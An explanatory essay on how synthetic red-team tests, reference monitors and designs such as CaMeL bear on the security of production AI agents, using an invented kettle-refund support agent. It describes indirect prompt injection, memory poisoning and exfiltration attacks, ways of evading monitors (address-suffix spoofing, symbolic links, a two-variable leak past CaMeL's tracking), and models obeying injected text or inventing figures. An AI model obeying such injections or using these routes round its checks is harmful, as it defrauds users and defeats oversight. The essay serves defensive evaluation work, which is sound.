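# What synthetic red-team tests can show about the security of production AI agents

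## What the tests contain and what they are asked to show

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools and reads their results in a loop until it judges the task finished. Companies now give agents access to mailboxes, bank accounts, code and customer records, so an attacker who hijacks one may get a payment or a stolen file, not just the bad text a hijacked chatbot would produce. Developers therefore red-team their agents, which means attacking them to find weaknesses before real attackers do. They do much of this in synthetic environments, where the records, tools or memory are made for the test. The most important attack here is indirect prompt injection, which places instructions in content that the agent reads while doing its task.

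Developers want to know about the system their customers use. Whether a result from a synthetic environment also holds for that system depends on which part of the agent produced the result and what the tester wants to conclude from it.

### One task, step by step

In an invented example, an online shop runs a customer-support agent, and a customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent has tools to look up an order, read product reviews, issue a refund, send an email and save a note. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the card used to pay, requires a member of staff for any refund over £100, and forbids sharing a customer's details with anyone else.

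*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 78 papers, breaks the agent loop into six steps, and the kettle refund request goes through all of them. The harness (the software around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tool calls and keeps its state) combines the shop's standing instructions with the customer's message. It may add retrieved text, such as the returns policy. The model may reason about a plan, and then it writes a tool call, here the order lookup with the order number as its parameter. The harness runs the call and adds the returned order record to the model's earlier input, and the loop starts again. On the next pass, the agent writes a note that this customer prefers refunds to replacements and saves it in its memory store, which keeps information for later sessions. On the pass after that, it issues the refund.

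By then everything the model has read sits in one sequence of text. Separators mark which parts came from the shop and which from the order record, but the separators are only more text. Wang and colleagues trace prompt injection to the lack of isolation between the privileges of different inputs, so a sentence in a delivery note can compete with the shop's own instructions. They treat system and user prompts as trusted, retrieval databases as partly trusted and tool results as untrusted. That classification suits a personal assistant better than a shop, where the "user" is a stranger who may want a refund he isn't owed, so the request itself has to count as a possible route of attack.

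In memory poisoning, hostile content enters the agent's memory store and causes harm later. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 66 studies, describes a path in which such content arrives through a tool, distorts the agent's reasoning, persists in memory and later brings about an unauthorised action. In the shop, a seller's review might lead the agent to save a false note about how that seller handles refunds. Nothing visible happens until a week later, when another customer complains and the agent retrieves the note and sends the money to the wrong place.

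A synthetic environment replaces some parts of the agent and keeps others:

| Part of the support agent | In production | In a typical synthetic test | Can an attacker write there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Real customers | A prompt the tester wrote, or a second model playing the customer | Yes, if the customer is the attacker |
| Orders and reviews | The shop's database | Invented records with a slot for the attack | Yes, through free-text fields |
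| Tools | Live refund and email services | Mock tools, imitations with no real effect | Through what they return, sometimes through their descriptions |
| Memory store | Notes from real sessions | Empty, or holding notes the tester wrote | Indirectly, by getting the agent to save something |
| Model | The version the shop currently uses | Often the same model | Not in these tests |
| Harness and permission checks | The shop's own code | Often a simpler loop that comes with the test | Not in these tests |

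Testers choose how much of a real system to replace. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps ten independently developed open-source applications running and replaces only some of the services they depend on. For example, a Gmail emulator replaces the mail provider, and a simulated backend replaces the trading account. One scenario is similar to the kettle shop. A third-party seller can submit a product review, a buyer's agent reads it, and the attacker tries to make the agent email the customer's account and order information to the seller. The oracle, the rule that decides whether an attack succeeded, searches the outgoing mail for the test customer's data. An agent's statement that it disclosed data does not count, because the statement may be false.

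### How testers build and score an environment

The basic design comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an environment with four settings: an office workspace, a Slack team chat, a travel agency and a bank. Newer models have overtaken the ones tested there, but later work still borrows the design.

Each setting has a state, a set of Python objects such as an inbox and a calendar. The researchers filled it with dummy data, partly by hand and partly with language models whose output they inspected, and left placeholders for attacks. The agent gets tools that read and change the state, 74 in all. A user task is an instruction plus a function that checks whether the agent carried it out. An injection task is an attacker's goal plus a function that checks whether the attacker achieved it. Every user task also comes with a sequence of tool calls that solves it, so the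 tester can place the attack in a field that the agent will open.

The test cases pair every user task with every injection task in the same setting. The workspace has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which makes 240 pairs. Slack adds 105 (21 × 5), travel 140 (20 × 7) and banking 144 (16 × 9), for 629 in total. The collection has since grown to over 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). An extended version in the US government's data catalogue, *agentdojo inspect*, adds a terminal environment and tasks on mass data theft.

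Ordinary code scores the tests, mainly by inspecting the state of the test environment after each run. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacked the agent might also hijack the judge.

Three numbers come out. Suppose the kettle shop's testers write 20 user tasks and 5 injection tasks, hence 100 pairs.

- Benign utility is the share of the 20 user tasks that the agent solves with no attack present. Say 16, or 80%.
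- Utility under attack is the share of the 100 pairs in which the agent solves the customer's task and does none of what the attacker wanted. Say 60%.
- Attack success rate is the share of the 100 pairs in which the attacker's goal is met. Say 15%.

The last two figures don't add up to 100% because in the other 25 pairs the attacker failed and the customer got no proper help either. Perhaps the injected text confused the agent, or perhaps the agent would have failed the task anyway. An agent that can't issue a correct refund can't issue a fraudulent one either, so it will have a low attack success rate. Consistent with this, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. AgentDojo partly addresses the problem by running each injection task alone, as if the user had asked for it, to see whether the agent can do it at all.

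The attack success rate also depends heavily on which pairs the testers wrote. Against GPT-4o, attacks in the Slack setting succeeded 92% of the time, which the researchers think is probably because attackers there controlled a large part of what the tools returned. One travel task had a success rate of zero. It required the agent both to book an expensive hotel and to email out the user's personal information, and the agent often did only one of the two. The oracle recorded those runs as failed attacks, so the failures may include runs in which the agent did email out the information.

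Building test environments by hand is slow, so *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a pipeline of language models to build them. A model takes example requests from two existing tool-use datasets, infers what kind of system would serve them, such as hospital billing, and lists that system's records, rules and operations. It then turns the list into a Python class whose methods are the tools. One agent calls the tools while another checks whether the results follow the rules, and the pipeline discards environments that score badly. Each environment costs about $0.59 to make, and each attack on it costs about $0.05.

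The pipeline also finds its own places to attack. It looks for free-text fields that some operation can write and some operation can read, runs the user's task without an attack, and keeps the fields the agent reads. In the kettle shop it would pick the delivery note and the review, but not the order number. After this filtering, the researchers had 28 test environments with 512 tools and 87 tasks. By their count, the tasks take 15.56 steps on average, compared with 4.19 in AgentDojo.

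A model also writes the code that scores each run. It splits each task, whether the user's or the attacker's, into conditions and writes a check for each one. The score is the share of conditions that the final state satisfies. An attack can therefore earn partial credit, so ToolHazard's attack success rate doesn't measure quite the same thing as AgentDojo's. Three master's students compared the checks with their own judgement on one run per task and agreed with them more than 95% of the time. That is respectable for generated code, but the errors could still be as large as the lowest attack success rates in the results. For GPT-5, the rate was 1.18% with the simplest of six ways of wording the injection and 59.14% with the most effective.

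### Why the data are invented

Privacy is the obvious reason to use synthetic data. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) set out to measure leaks from a banking agent. Real conversations between customers and such agents would have been ideal, but privacy concerns make them scarce. So they had language models play a bank's agent, list the kinds of information a bank collects, and propose services that use it. They then curated the output into tools, data fields and tasks.

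Invented data also come with known answers. A tester who made up the customer's address can search the outgoing mail for it with a line of code, and knows what the correct refund was. With live data, somebody would have to read the mail and decide whether it gave away anything private. Synthetic tests are also easier to repeat. An attack may leave a note in memory or empty a refund budget, which changes the starting point for the next run, so Zhou and colleagues restore their shop from a snapshot between runs. The tests harm nobody, because the refunds move no money and the stolen addresses belong to no one.

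These are good reasons to invent the data. They give no grounds for thinking that the invented shop resembles the real one.

### Properties of the code and tendencies of the model

Two of the defences that Debenedetti and colleagues tried differ in kind. One is a tool filter, in which the model picks the tools that the task needs before it reads any outside content, and the harness withholds the rest. Suppose a customer asks only where her parcel is, and the filter leaves the agent only the order lookup. No review or delivery note can cause a refund, however it is worded, because the agent has no refund tool to call. This is an architectural property, meaning that the structure and code around the model enforce it whatever the model outputs.

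The other defence, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after every tool result in the hope that the model will stick to it. Whatever protection this gives is a behavioural property, a tendency of the model itself, such as how often it obeys injected instructions. Testers can only measure it as a frequency, which may change with the model version, the task or the wording of the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues doubted that sandwiching would work against an attacker who wrote the injection with that defence in mind.

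An architectural property covers only what the code controls. The tool filter failed to stop 7.5% of the attacks. In 17% of the test cases, the tools that the user's task requires are also enough for the attack. The kettle customer's request is such a case, because it needs the refund tool and the filter doesn't control where the refund goes. A reference monitor, code that checks every proposed action against a fixed policy, could block a refund to the wrong card. The filter also depends on the model to choose the tools sensibly. That choice is part of the model's behaviour, although the model makes it before the attacker's text reaches it.

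Behavioural measurements can reverse when the same defences are tested again. Debenedetti and colleagues found that many defences raised GPT-4o's benign utility, presumably by keeping the original instructions in view. Alizadeh and colleagues tested defences from the same software on a model also named GPT-4o, using their own attacks in the banking setting, and found that all except the injection detector lowered benign utility.

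### Four claims

Someone who has run the kettle shop's test may want to draw any of four conclusions from it, and these require very different evidence.

An **existence claim** is a claim that a particular flaw is present, for example, that a seller's review can make this agent email out a customer's address. One run can be enough to establish it, provided the oracle confirmed that the address was sent and the production agent reads reviews by the same route. Failing to find a flaw is much weaker evidence that none exists. Zhou and colleagues point out that when an automated attack tool finds nothing, it is unclear whether the agent resisted or the tool never reached the weakness.

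An **invariant claim** is that no action outside the policy can execute, for example that no refund over £100 can be paid without staff approval. One run can refute the claim, but no number of runs can prove it because it covers every possible input, so the support has to come from the code. If every refund passes through one function that checks the amount and the approval, and the agent has no other route to the payment system, the claim is true whatever the model writes. A synthetic test can exercise that function, but it can't show whether the production system has another route.

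Even the **comparative claim**, that design A is safer than design B, can be wrong, because the flaws of an artificial environment may affect the two designs differently. Wang and colleagues' review of prompt injection found that existing benchmarks mostly use tasks that the user's prompt specifies in full, which favours defences that block or ignore whatever the agent reads later. The support agent has to act on what it reads. A defence that suppressed the order record would win the benchmark but be useless to the shop, because the agent could not see that the order was damaged in transit and a refund was due.

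Comparisons between models have the same weakness. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models from 2024 and 2025 through three agent-safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, but second to last on InjecAgent, which tests whether it follows injected instructions. A shop worried about injected instructions in reviews would choose badly if it relied on the AgentHarm ranking. The benchmarks measure different behaviours, so their disagreement doesn't make any of them invalid, but a claim that one model is safer than another needs to specify the threat. Comparing only a few models can also mislead. Results from seven models showed an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm safety and a measure from R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge records of other agents' behaviour (a rank correlation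 of −0.64), but the trade-off vanished with 18 models (+0.02).

A **rate claim** states how often attacks succeed in production, for example that attacks on the shop's agent succeed x% of the time. This is the conclusion people are most likely to draw from an attack success rate, and the hardest to justify. AgentDojo gives every pair of user task and injection task equal weight, whereas real attackers look for what works and repeat it. The attack success rate against GPT-5 ranged from 1.18% to 59.14% when only the wording around the injected instruction changed, so any single figure for GPT-5 is an average over wordings that the testers chose. Mou and colleagues present ToolHazard as a reproducible stress test and warn against reading it as a direct estimate of production risk. Published studies also do not all measure the same thing. Baek and colleagues compare AgentDojo's checks on attacker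 goals with a study that counts altered answers on a multiple-choice exam and another that counts invented personal data recovered from an attacker's output.

### Three kinds of validity

Researchers call a test valid when it supports the claim drawn from it, and they commonly divide validity into three kinds. For the support agent, internal validity means that the result has the cause the tester thinks it has. For example, the agent refused the fraudulent refund because it disregarded the injected text, not because the mock refund tool returned an error. Construct validity means that the oracle counts the harm the shop cares about. External validity means that the result would also hold with the shop's live tools and real records and customers.

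Agent benchmarks often have flaws that undermine their internal validity. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the full logs of agents on τ-bench Airline, a simulated customer-service test. They found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered one of the benchmark's reliability scores by nearly 50%. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) assessed ten widely used benchmarks and found flaws that could distort estimates of agents' performance by up to 100% in relative terms. Both papers concern tests of capability. In a security test, the same faults can make an agent look more secure than it is, because a broken tool can make attacks fail as well as legitimate tasks.

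Construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, depends partly on how the test defines a successful attack. Alizadeh and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any sensitive data left the bank. They then rescored the runs in which the injection asked for a password plus one other item, counting only leaked passwords. Only two models had leaked passwords, GPT-3.5 in 18.75% of cases and Llama-4 in 12.5%. Which score is right depends on which leaks the bank wants to prevent. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (2025) acknowledges a similar gap. It counts an attack as successful if the agent invokes the intended command tool, which shows that the attacker has taken control but not that the command would do damage on a locked-down machine.

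The same study reports results from six coding agents and warns that they may not hold for later versions, as prompts, tool descriptions and filters change. How much this problem of external validity matters depends on the claim. An existence claim about the kettle shop requires little more than that the production agent have the same weak path. A rate claim requires the production mix of requests, records and attackers to match the test's, and a tester who invented all three cannot tell from the test alone whether they match.

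## Testing the enforcement layer apart from the model

The kettle shop wants to be sure its agent can never refund a card other than the one the customer used. This is an invariant claim, and the shop can test it without knowing how often its model obeys injected instructions. The testers assume the model proposes whatever refunds an attacker wants, run the real code that checks refunds on those proposals, and see which ones go through.

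The code that checks tool calls, called a reference monitor, sits between the model and the tools. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally defines a monitor as an initial state and two functions. The decision function takes the current state, the tool's name and the call's arguments, and returns a response and a new state. The update function changes the state after the agent's other steps. For example, the shop's monitor could withdraw the email tool after the agent opens a seller's review, because the review is untrusted content.

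Neither function takes the model as an input, so the model affects the result only through the steps it chooses. A monitor that decides correctly for every possible sequence of steps will therefore do so with any model the shop uses. This lets a tester replace the model with a script that issues forbidden calls, including ones the current model would never make but its successor might.

Several recent designs start from this assumption. The threat model in *ToolFence* (2026) trusts only the code that controls execution and doesn't assume that the model can resist injection. *Agenra* (2026) aims to block forbidden calls "even when the agent deliberately proposes them". *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to the operating system. It studies attacks that corrupt an agent's own memory, instructions and settings, and assumes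 that the attacker has already hijacked the agent. In 35 of the 55 attacks, a model read the malicious content and wrote it to a file. In the other 20, the researchers ran the harmful file operation themselves under the agent's user account. All 55 are valid tests of the operating system's defences, but only the 35 show that a model can be induced to corrupt the agent's own files.

Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested a monitor for an agent that manages files. The monitor admits a stored record only if its signature is valid, and permits deletions only within the area that an access token covers. In 1,350 sandbox trials it rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and no file outside a token's scope was deleted. Those 750 trials ended before any model ran, so the second result rests on the other 600, in which only 83 attempted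 deletions were aimed outside the scope. Of those 83, 34 used symbolic links that would have passed a check on the written path alone. Leong calls this a functional-correctness test, because the checks are deterministic, and doesn't offer it as an estimate of robustness against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and revise the attack after each failure. A separate battery of 473 attacks on the monitor found one flaw in its code, since patched, which is the kind of problem this testing is best at finding.

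### What has to hold in production

The result carries over to the production system provided that every action passes through the monitor, the policy is right, the tools do what the policy assumes, and the trusted code is intact.

The first condition fails if the shop has an old returns script that calls the payment service directly. The monitor may pass every test while the script still pays out money. *AGATE* (2026), which describes a monitor inside an agent's harness, treats the deciding code as trusted, along with the mechanism that intercepts tool calls, the delivery of genuine approvals, and the access controls that protect the policy. A test environment may supply its own versions of the last three, in which case the test doesn't check the ones the shop uses.

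A monitor can't enforce a rule that nobody wrote. If the shop's policy covers refunds to cards but not store credit, an attacker can ask for store credit. In some designs, a model also helps to set the policy. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes ROPE, which first uses a model to work out what the user's request covers, then uses fixed code to allow sensitive values only from trusted origins. The paper's evaluation used GPT-5 for the first step, where the original ROPE work had used Claude Opus. The fixed code enforces its rules equally well with either model, but the two models may interpret the same request differently. The invariant is therefore only that no action falls outside the policy the model set, and the tester has to measure the model's part in setting it as behaviour.

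The third condition concerns the information the monitor relies on. *Agenra* describes a compromised directory that returns the wrong address while the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly. In the kettle shop, the monitor compares the refund card with the card in the order record, so it will approve the theft if an attacker can change that record.

The fourth condition can fail even when the monitor has been proved correct. *Agenra* checks calls with a core compiled from Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs about programs. The boundary around that core relies on object identity within one Python process, which doesn't restrict arbitrary Python code. An agent that could run its own code in that process might therefore bypass the monitor.

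### CaMeL: a guarantee argued from the design

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is a leading example of an agent whose security depends on its design. Its privileged model reads the user's request, but no untrusted data, and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. Its quarantined model reads the untrusted data but has no tools and can only return values. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program, calls the tools and labels every value with its origin. Before each tool call, it runs the relevant policies, which are Python functions, on the labelled values. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only change the value of a variable and can't send instructions back to the privileged model.

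For the broken kettle, the program might look up the order, have the quarantined model check whether the delivery note reports damage, and refund the original card if it does. A hidden instruction in the note to email the customer's address to a stranger would fail, however persuasive it was, because the program has no email step. A different instruction could make the quarantined model report damage to an intact kettle, and the program would then pay a refund that nobody was owed. CaMeL's structure protects the sequence of actions, but it relies on policies to protect the values those actions use.

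The argument for CaMeL's security is about its design, and it has gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) points out that CaMeL has no theorem proving that its tracking of information is sound, and identifies two leaks. One arises when a program skips a step. If a program emails a stranger only when an account balance is high, CaMeL blocks the email because the decision to send it depends on a secret. But a program can avoid the block by using two variables, A and B, that both start as true. If the balance is high, the program sets A to false, and CaMeL marks A as secret. If A is still true, the program sets B to false. When the balance is high, this second step doesn't run, so B stays true and CaMeL never marks it as secret. The program then sends the email if B is true. The email therefore goes out exactly when the balance is high, but CaMeL treats the decision to send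 it as public.

The other leak comes from code around the interpreter, where an ordinary loop that CaMeL doesn't track restarts failed runs. Whether the policy blocked a run can depend on secret data, so each run may reveal one yes-or-no answer about that data. Because the loop allows many runs, an attacker can collect enough answers to recover the whole secret.

Both leaks require an unusually structured program, and CaMeL's planner writes programs from the user's request alone, so an attacker would need some influence over that request. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents and defences, lists a trusted request and correct policies among CaMeL's assumptions. The kettle shop can't trust the request, because a customer writes it.

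CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. This is evidence that the assistant still works with the protection in place. Attacked runs can also expose mistakes in the code, but they don't establish the guarantee, because a benchmark of ordinary injections is unlikely to reveal either leak.

The utility score also depends on the configuration. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, switching on its policy checks halved the share of tasks it solved. A utility score quoted alongside the security argument must therefore come from the same settings. The policies are also specific to the benchmark. *Evolution Under Fire* left CaMeL out of one comparison because its common setup could not faithfully represent CaMeL's interpreter and policies without replacing the core of the defence. The kettle shop would have to write its own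 policies, and AgentDojo can't show whether they are any good. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to several agents that send each other messages. Its evaluations use a trivial policy, so they test the separation of instructions from data but not the rules that a deployment would add.

Garby and colleagues replaced the informal argument with a computer-checked proof. They built an agent in a language they designed and proved that secret or untrusted data can't influence protected results except where the program explicitly permits it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had listed such a proof, along with protection against timing leaks, among the things CaMeL needed before production use. The proof covers only the new language, so CaMeL still lacks one. On the banking tasks, the agent solved about as many as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policy checks turned off, and it resisted the attack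 in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. Those two failures don't necessarily contradict the proof, which is about how labelled data flows. The benchmark counts how often attackers achieve their goals, and they may still do so through a flow the program permits.

### Thirteen tasks, twelve tools and four monitors

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tests four monitors against the same attacks. Five of the agent's twelve tools read data such as emails and database records. The other seven send email, post data to a website, write files, delete files, change a configuration, set a control value on equipment or run a shell command. Each of the thirteen tasks needs one to three tool calls. The attack arrives in something the agent reads and either adds a call or rewrites the next one. The oracle compares the executed actions with those the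 user's request authorises, independently of the defence.

The loosest monitor only limits which tools a task may use. The next also checks the arguments of each call, but naively, and the third hardens those checks. The strictest monitor permits only the actions the particular task requires and adds a rule about where confidential data may go.

In most of the experiments no language model took part. A formula gave the probability that the agent obeyed an injected instruction:

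P(obey) = σ(a₀ + u + b·s − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here a₀ is the model's basic susceptibility, u is an adjustment for the task, s is the strength of the attack and b is the weight given to that strength. The last term, δ, is the protection from a guardrail. A guardrail is a defence that relies on a model's judgement, such as a warning in the prompt. With the default a₀ of −1.1 and with u and s at zero, the agent obeys the attack 25% of the time. A prompt guardrail, with an assumed δ of 1.5, lowers this to 7%.

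The researchers then varied a₀ from −4, for a model that hardly ever obeys, to 4, for one that nearly always does. The success rate of a single attack rose from 2.2% to 98.2% with only the prompt guardrail, and from 0.5% to 7.7% with the strictest monitor. A more obedient model passes more attacks on to the monitor, but the monitor stops the same ones as before.

The harshest test assumed a fully compromised model, which always obeys and tries every variant of every attack in the library. Every guardrail failed in 100% of episodes. This result is nearly true by definition, because guardrails rely on the judgement that this model has lost. The strictest monitor let at least one attack through in 23.1% of episodes, but none of these attacks was severe, which the researchers defined as 8 or more on their ten-point harm scale.

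| Defence | Attack variants admitted, of 33 | Tasks where a simulated compromised model succeeded, of 13 | Attacks executed, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Attacks executed, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 13 | 66% | 86% |
| List of permitted tools | 27 | 12 | 42% | 67% |
| Naive argument checks | 18 | 12 | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 | 8 | 9% | 22% |
| Task-bound permissions | 1 | 3 | 1.3% | 7.7% |

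The simulation's percentages are shares of thirteen tasks, so 7.7% is one task and 23.1% is three. A compromised model tries every attack, so each task has the same result every time, determined by whether the policy permits any attack. The average harm behind the strictest monitor, 0.69 out of 10, is 9/13. That matches three tasks with a harm of 3, the score for writing a file, and ten with none.

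These figures therefore describe only the test suite, and neither 7.7% nor 23.1% predicts how often attacks would succeed against a working agent. The researchers wrote the tasks themselves and didn't weight them by how often such tasks occur in practice. If they had added thirteen more tasks in which the strictest monitor blocked every attack, its figure would have fallen from 23.1% to 11.5% without any change to the monitor.

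The 33 variants write the arguments of an attack in different ways, and all have the effect the attacker intended. One class exploits checks that compare only the end of an address. For example, if the kettle shop allowed email only to addresses ending in its own domain name, a stranger could register a longer name that ends in the same letters. The naive monitor would admit 18 of the 33 variants and the hardened one 6. When a simulated attacker varied the arguments over up to 25 attempts, the naive monitor failed in 84.6% of campaigns and the hardened one in 30.8%.

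The runs with real models show no such difference. With the smaller model, attacks succeeded 10% of the time behind the naive monitor and 9% behind the hardened one. With the larger model, the rates were 21% and 22%. These models don't try alternative ways of writing the arguments, so they never exploited the naive monitor's weaknesses. A team that tested its monitor only with models like these would conclude that hardening the checks had been a waste of effort.

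Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that the strictest monitor's near-perfect result is partly built in, because its permissions are identical to the oracle's list of authorised actions. If both lists wrongly allowed some action, the test would record no failure. But the researchers also simulated an incomplete policy by removing rules at random. When each rule had an 80% chance of being present, the average harm from a compromised model rose from 0.69 to 1.62, and at 60% it was 3.21.

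Many policies rely on human approval, including the shop's rule for refunds over £100. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who at first misses one harmful request in ten and does worse as requests pile up. With no monitor in front of the reviewer, a compromised model got a severe action approved in every episode. Even when the researchers stopped tiredness and repeated requests from raising the miss rate, the model succeeded in 92.6% of episodes, because every request was another chance. At one miss in ten, 22 requests give an attacker a 90% chance of at least one approval. A rule in code that allowed only one request per episode cut the share of episodes with a severe action to 17.3%. The simulated reviewer is a formula, so these figures don't describe real staff, but any reviewer who sometimes errs is vulnerable to an attacker who can make unlimited requests.

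### The runs with real models

Aljumaily and colleagues also ran the thirteen tasks with two open-weights models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have about 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They used 156 attack episodes for each combination of model and defence. With the strictest monitor in place, the smaller model proposed the attacker's call in 64% of episodes and the larger model in 84%. The monitor let through 2 attacks (1.3%) with the smaller model and 12 (7.7%) with the larger.

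All 14 came from one task, in which the agent writes a report on equipment pressure and the attack makes it write something false. The monitor allows this because the agent is supposed to write the report. Each model ran 156 episodes over 13 tasks, or 12 per task, so the larger model wrote the false report every time and the smaller one twice. The percentages still depend on the model, but the researchers note that the set of attacks the monitor can let through stayed the same.

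The evidence covers two small models and a fixed set of attacks. The oracle also required the attacker's exact phrase in the false report, so it missed paraphrases. The size of the models matters less for claims about the monitor than for claims about the models' obedience, but it still matters. The argument that the model makes no difference holds only if the monitor is right about every possible call, and the researchers tested it only on the 33 variants they had thought of. A more capable model under an attacker's control, or a patient person, might find another variant that the monitor misjudges.

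### What a simulated model gets wrong

In the formula for obedience, attacks differ only in strength, and a stronger attack always works more often. Aljumaily and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with six levels of attack, and the results contradicted it. Without a guardrail, the model obeyed in 4%, 21%, 50%, 4%, 0% and 4% of samples, from the supposedly weakest level to the strongest. The levels were different kinds of attack. A claim that the document's owner required the action worked half the time, while an urgent system notice almost never did.

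The assumption that the prompt guardrail would sharply reduce obedience was also wrong. The model obeyed in 20 of 144 samples without the guardrail and 18 of 144 with it. The rates for individual levels are rough because each level had only 24 samples per condition, but no smoothly rising curve would fit them.

When the researchers put the measured rates into the simulation, the monitor results did not change. After ten attempts with the most effective kind of attack, the strictest monitor still failed in 7.7% of cases and the hardened one in about 31%. This doesn't independently confirm the monitor results, because after enough attempts the model obeys at least once, and the outcome then depends only on what the monitor lets through. Almost any assumption about how often the model obeys would have led to the same figures.

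The simulation predicted that a persistent attacker would nearly always defeat a guardrail combining marked-up untrusted text with a detector. With the real 7B model, the same combination stopped every attack, even when the attacker had ten attempts. However, those attacks were not designed to fool the detector, and adaptive attackers have broken many such defences, so the 0% attack success rate with the real model may be as misleading as the near-100% rate in the simulation.

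In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured the gap between a mock and a real model. They studied models that help security staff read computer logs. An attacker can put instructions in these logs because he writes parts of them, such as the web addresses he requests. The researchers generated synthetic logs and gave them to GPT-4o-mini and to a mock analyst, a deterministic program they had calibrated to published findings on prompt injection. They compared the two under 48 combinations of attack type, defence and task.

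For direct commands to ignore earlier instructions, the mock predicted that 92% of malicious log entries would pass as harmless when there was no defence, but none did on the real model. The mock was calibrated on studies from a time when such commands worked well. False claims of authority got 68% of malicious entries past the undefended real model. Across all conditions for a task, the correlation between mock and real success rates was between 0.22 and 0.47. For one type of attack on summaries, the mock predicted 95% and the real figure was 96%, but nobody could have known in advance which of its predictions to believe. Pandey and Bhujang conclude that mock-based studies are good for suggesting hypotheses but should not count as evidence of a model's robustness. Their comparison used a single model and no production logs, so the size of the gap between mock and real results may differ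 elsewhere.

Both studies used a simulated model that turned out to be inaccurate. One study's main conclusion still held because its simulated model only had to supply calls for the monitor to judge. The other study was trying to predict whether the model would obey, so the simulated model's error made the result wrong.

### Why a zero needs a control

Suppose the kettle shop runs 500 tests and records no refund to a wrong card. If the model never proposed such a refund, the monitor had nothing to block, so the tests don't show whether it works. The shop needs a control arm, a set of runs without the monitor, to show that wrong-card refunds would otherwise have occurred.

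In an example from outside security, *PEN-STACK* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes a set of tools for agents that plan how to insert genes into a human genome. The toolset's code is meant to ensure that every number it reports comes from a validated tool, so the agent can't pass off an invented figure as a result. With the tools, three models invented nothing across forty planning goals. The researchers attribute the protection against invented figures to how the software is built, and treat the forty goals only as a limited observation of how the agents behaved.

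In the control runs, the same models had no tools and an ordinary prompt. Each goal asked for six quantities that a model can't work out by itself, or 240 per model. The models invented between 97.1% and 100% of them, so the goals clearly did lead models to make things up. A third set of runs, also without tools, added an explicit instruction against invention. Two models then invented nothing, and the third invented 5 of the 240. A results table can therefore show the same zero whether a prompt or code prevented the invention. The zero from the prompt held for only two of the three models, and its 95% upper bound was 1.58%.

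The control isn't ideal because the protected models also had access to tools that could supply the right numbers, so they had less reason to invent any. A cleaner comparison would give both groups the same tools and differ only in enforcement. The smallest model also finished little of the work, resolving only 27% of the required quantities through a tool. Ali and colleagues also documented, through tests, that the guarantee protects results only inside one running program. Once the software sends a result to another program as ordinary data, the recipient can alter it.

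Aljumaily and colleagues have a stronger control because they recorded both what the model proposed and what the monitor allowed. The larger model proposed the attacker's call in 84% of episodes, so the strictest monitor had many such calls to block. They counted only calls that served the attacker, because the smaller model also made forbidden calls when nobody was attacking it.

### Permissions that exist only in the prompt

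A test can also leave out the enforcement layer. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for automated red-teaming, sends prompts to a model and scores the replies. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), any memory, roles or permissions in such tests are "simulated constructs rather than enforced system controls". One example tells the model that it is now an administrator and asks for privileged operations. A scorer then checks whether the model refuses.

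The kettle shop's version would be a prompt that says "you may refund up to £100", followed by a message from a customer who claims that the manager has raised the limit. This test contains no permission check, so it can't show whether the real one works. A refusal shows only that this model refused this request. If the model agrees, the production system may still have a monitor that blocks the payment.

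PyRIT is designed to test how models respond. The Cloud Security Alliance rates its support for prompt-level testing as strong, but notes that it can't observe actual tool calls. To find out whether an agent carried out a forbidden action or saved a false memory, testers have to connect PyRIT to the agent framework's records.

### Permitted actions with false content

The false pressure report got past the strictest monitor because it differed from a true report only in what it said. Chen and colleagues describe this problem formally for operating systems. Let π(x) stand for everything a defence receives about an operation x, such as the account that requests it, the file it affects and the type of change. If an attack a and a legitimate update ℓ satisfy

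π(a) = π(ℓ),

then a policy that decides from π alone must treat them alike. It can allow both or block both. In their experiments, controls on the agent's files either left other ways to change them or, when they stopped every change that the researchers tried, also stopped the corresponding legitimate updates.

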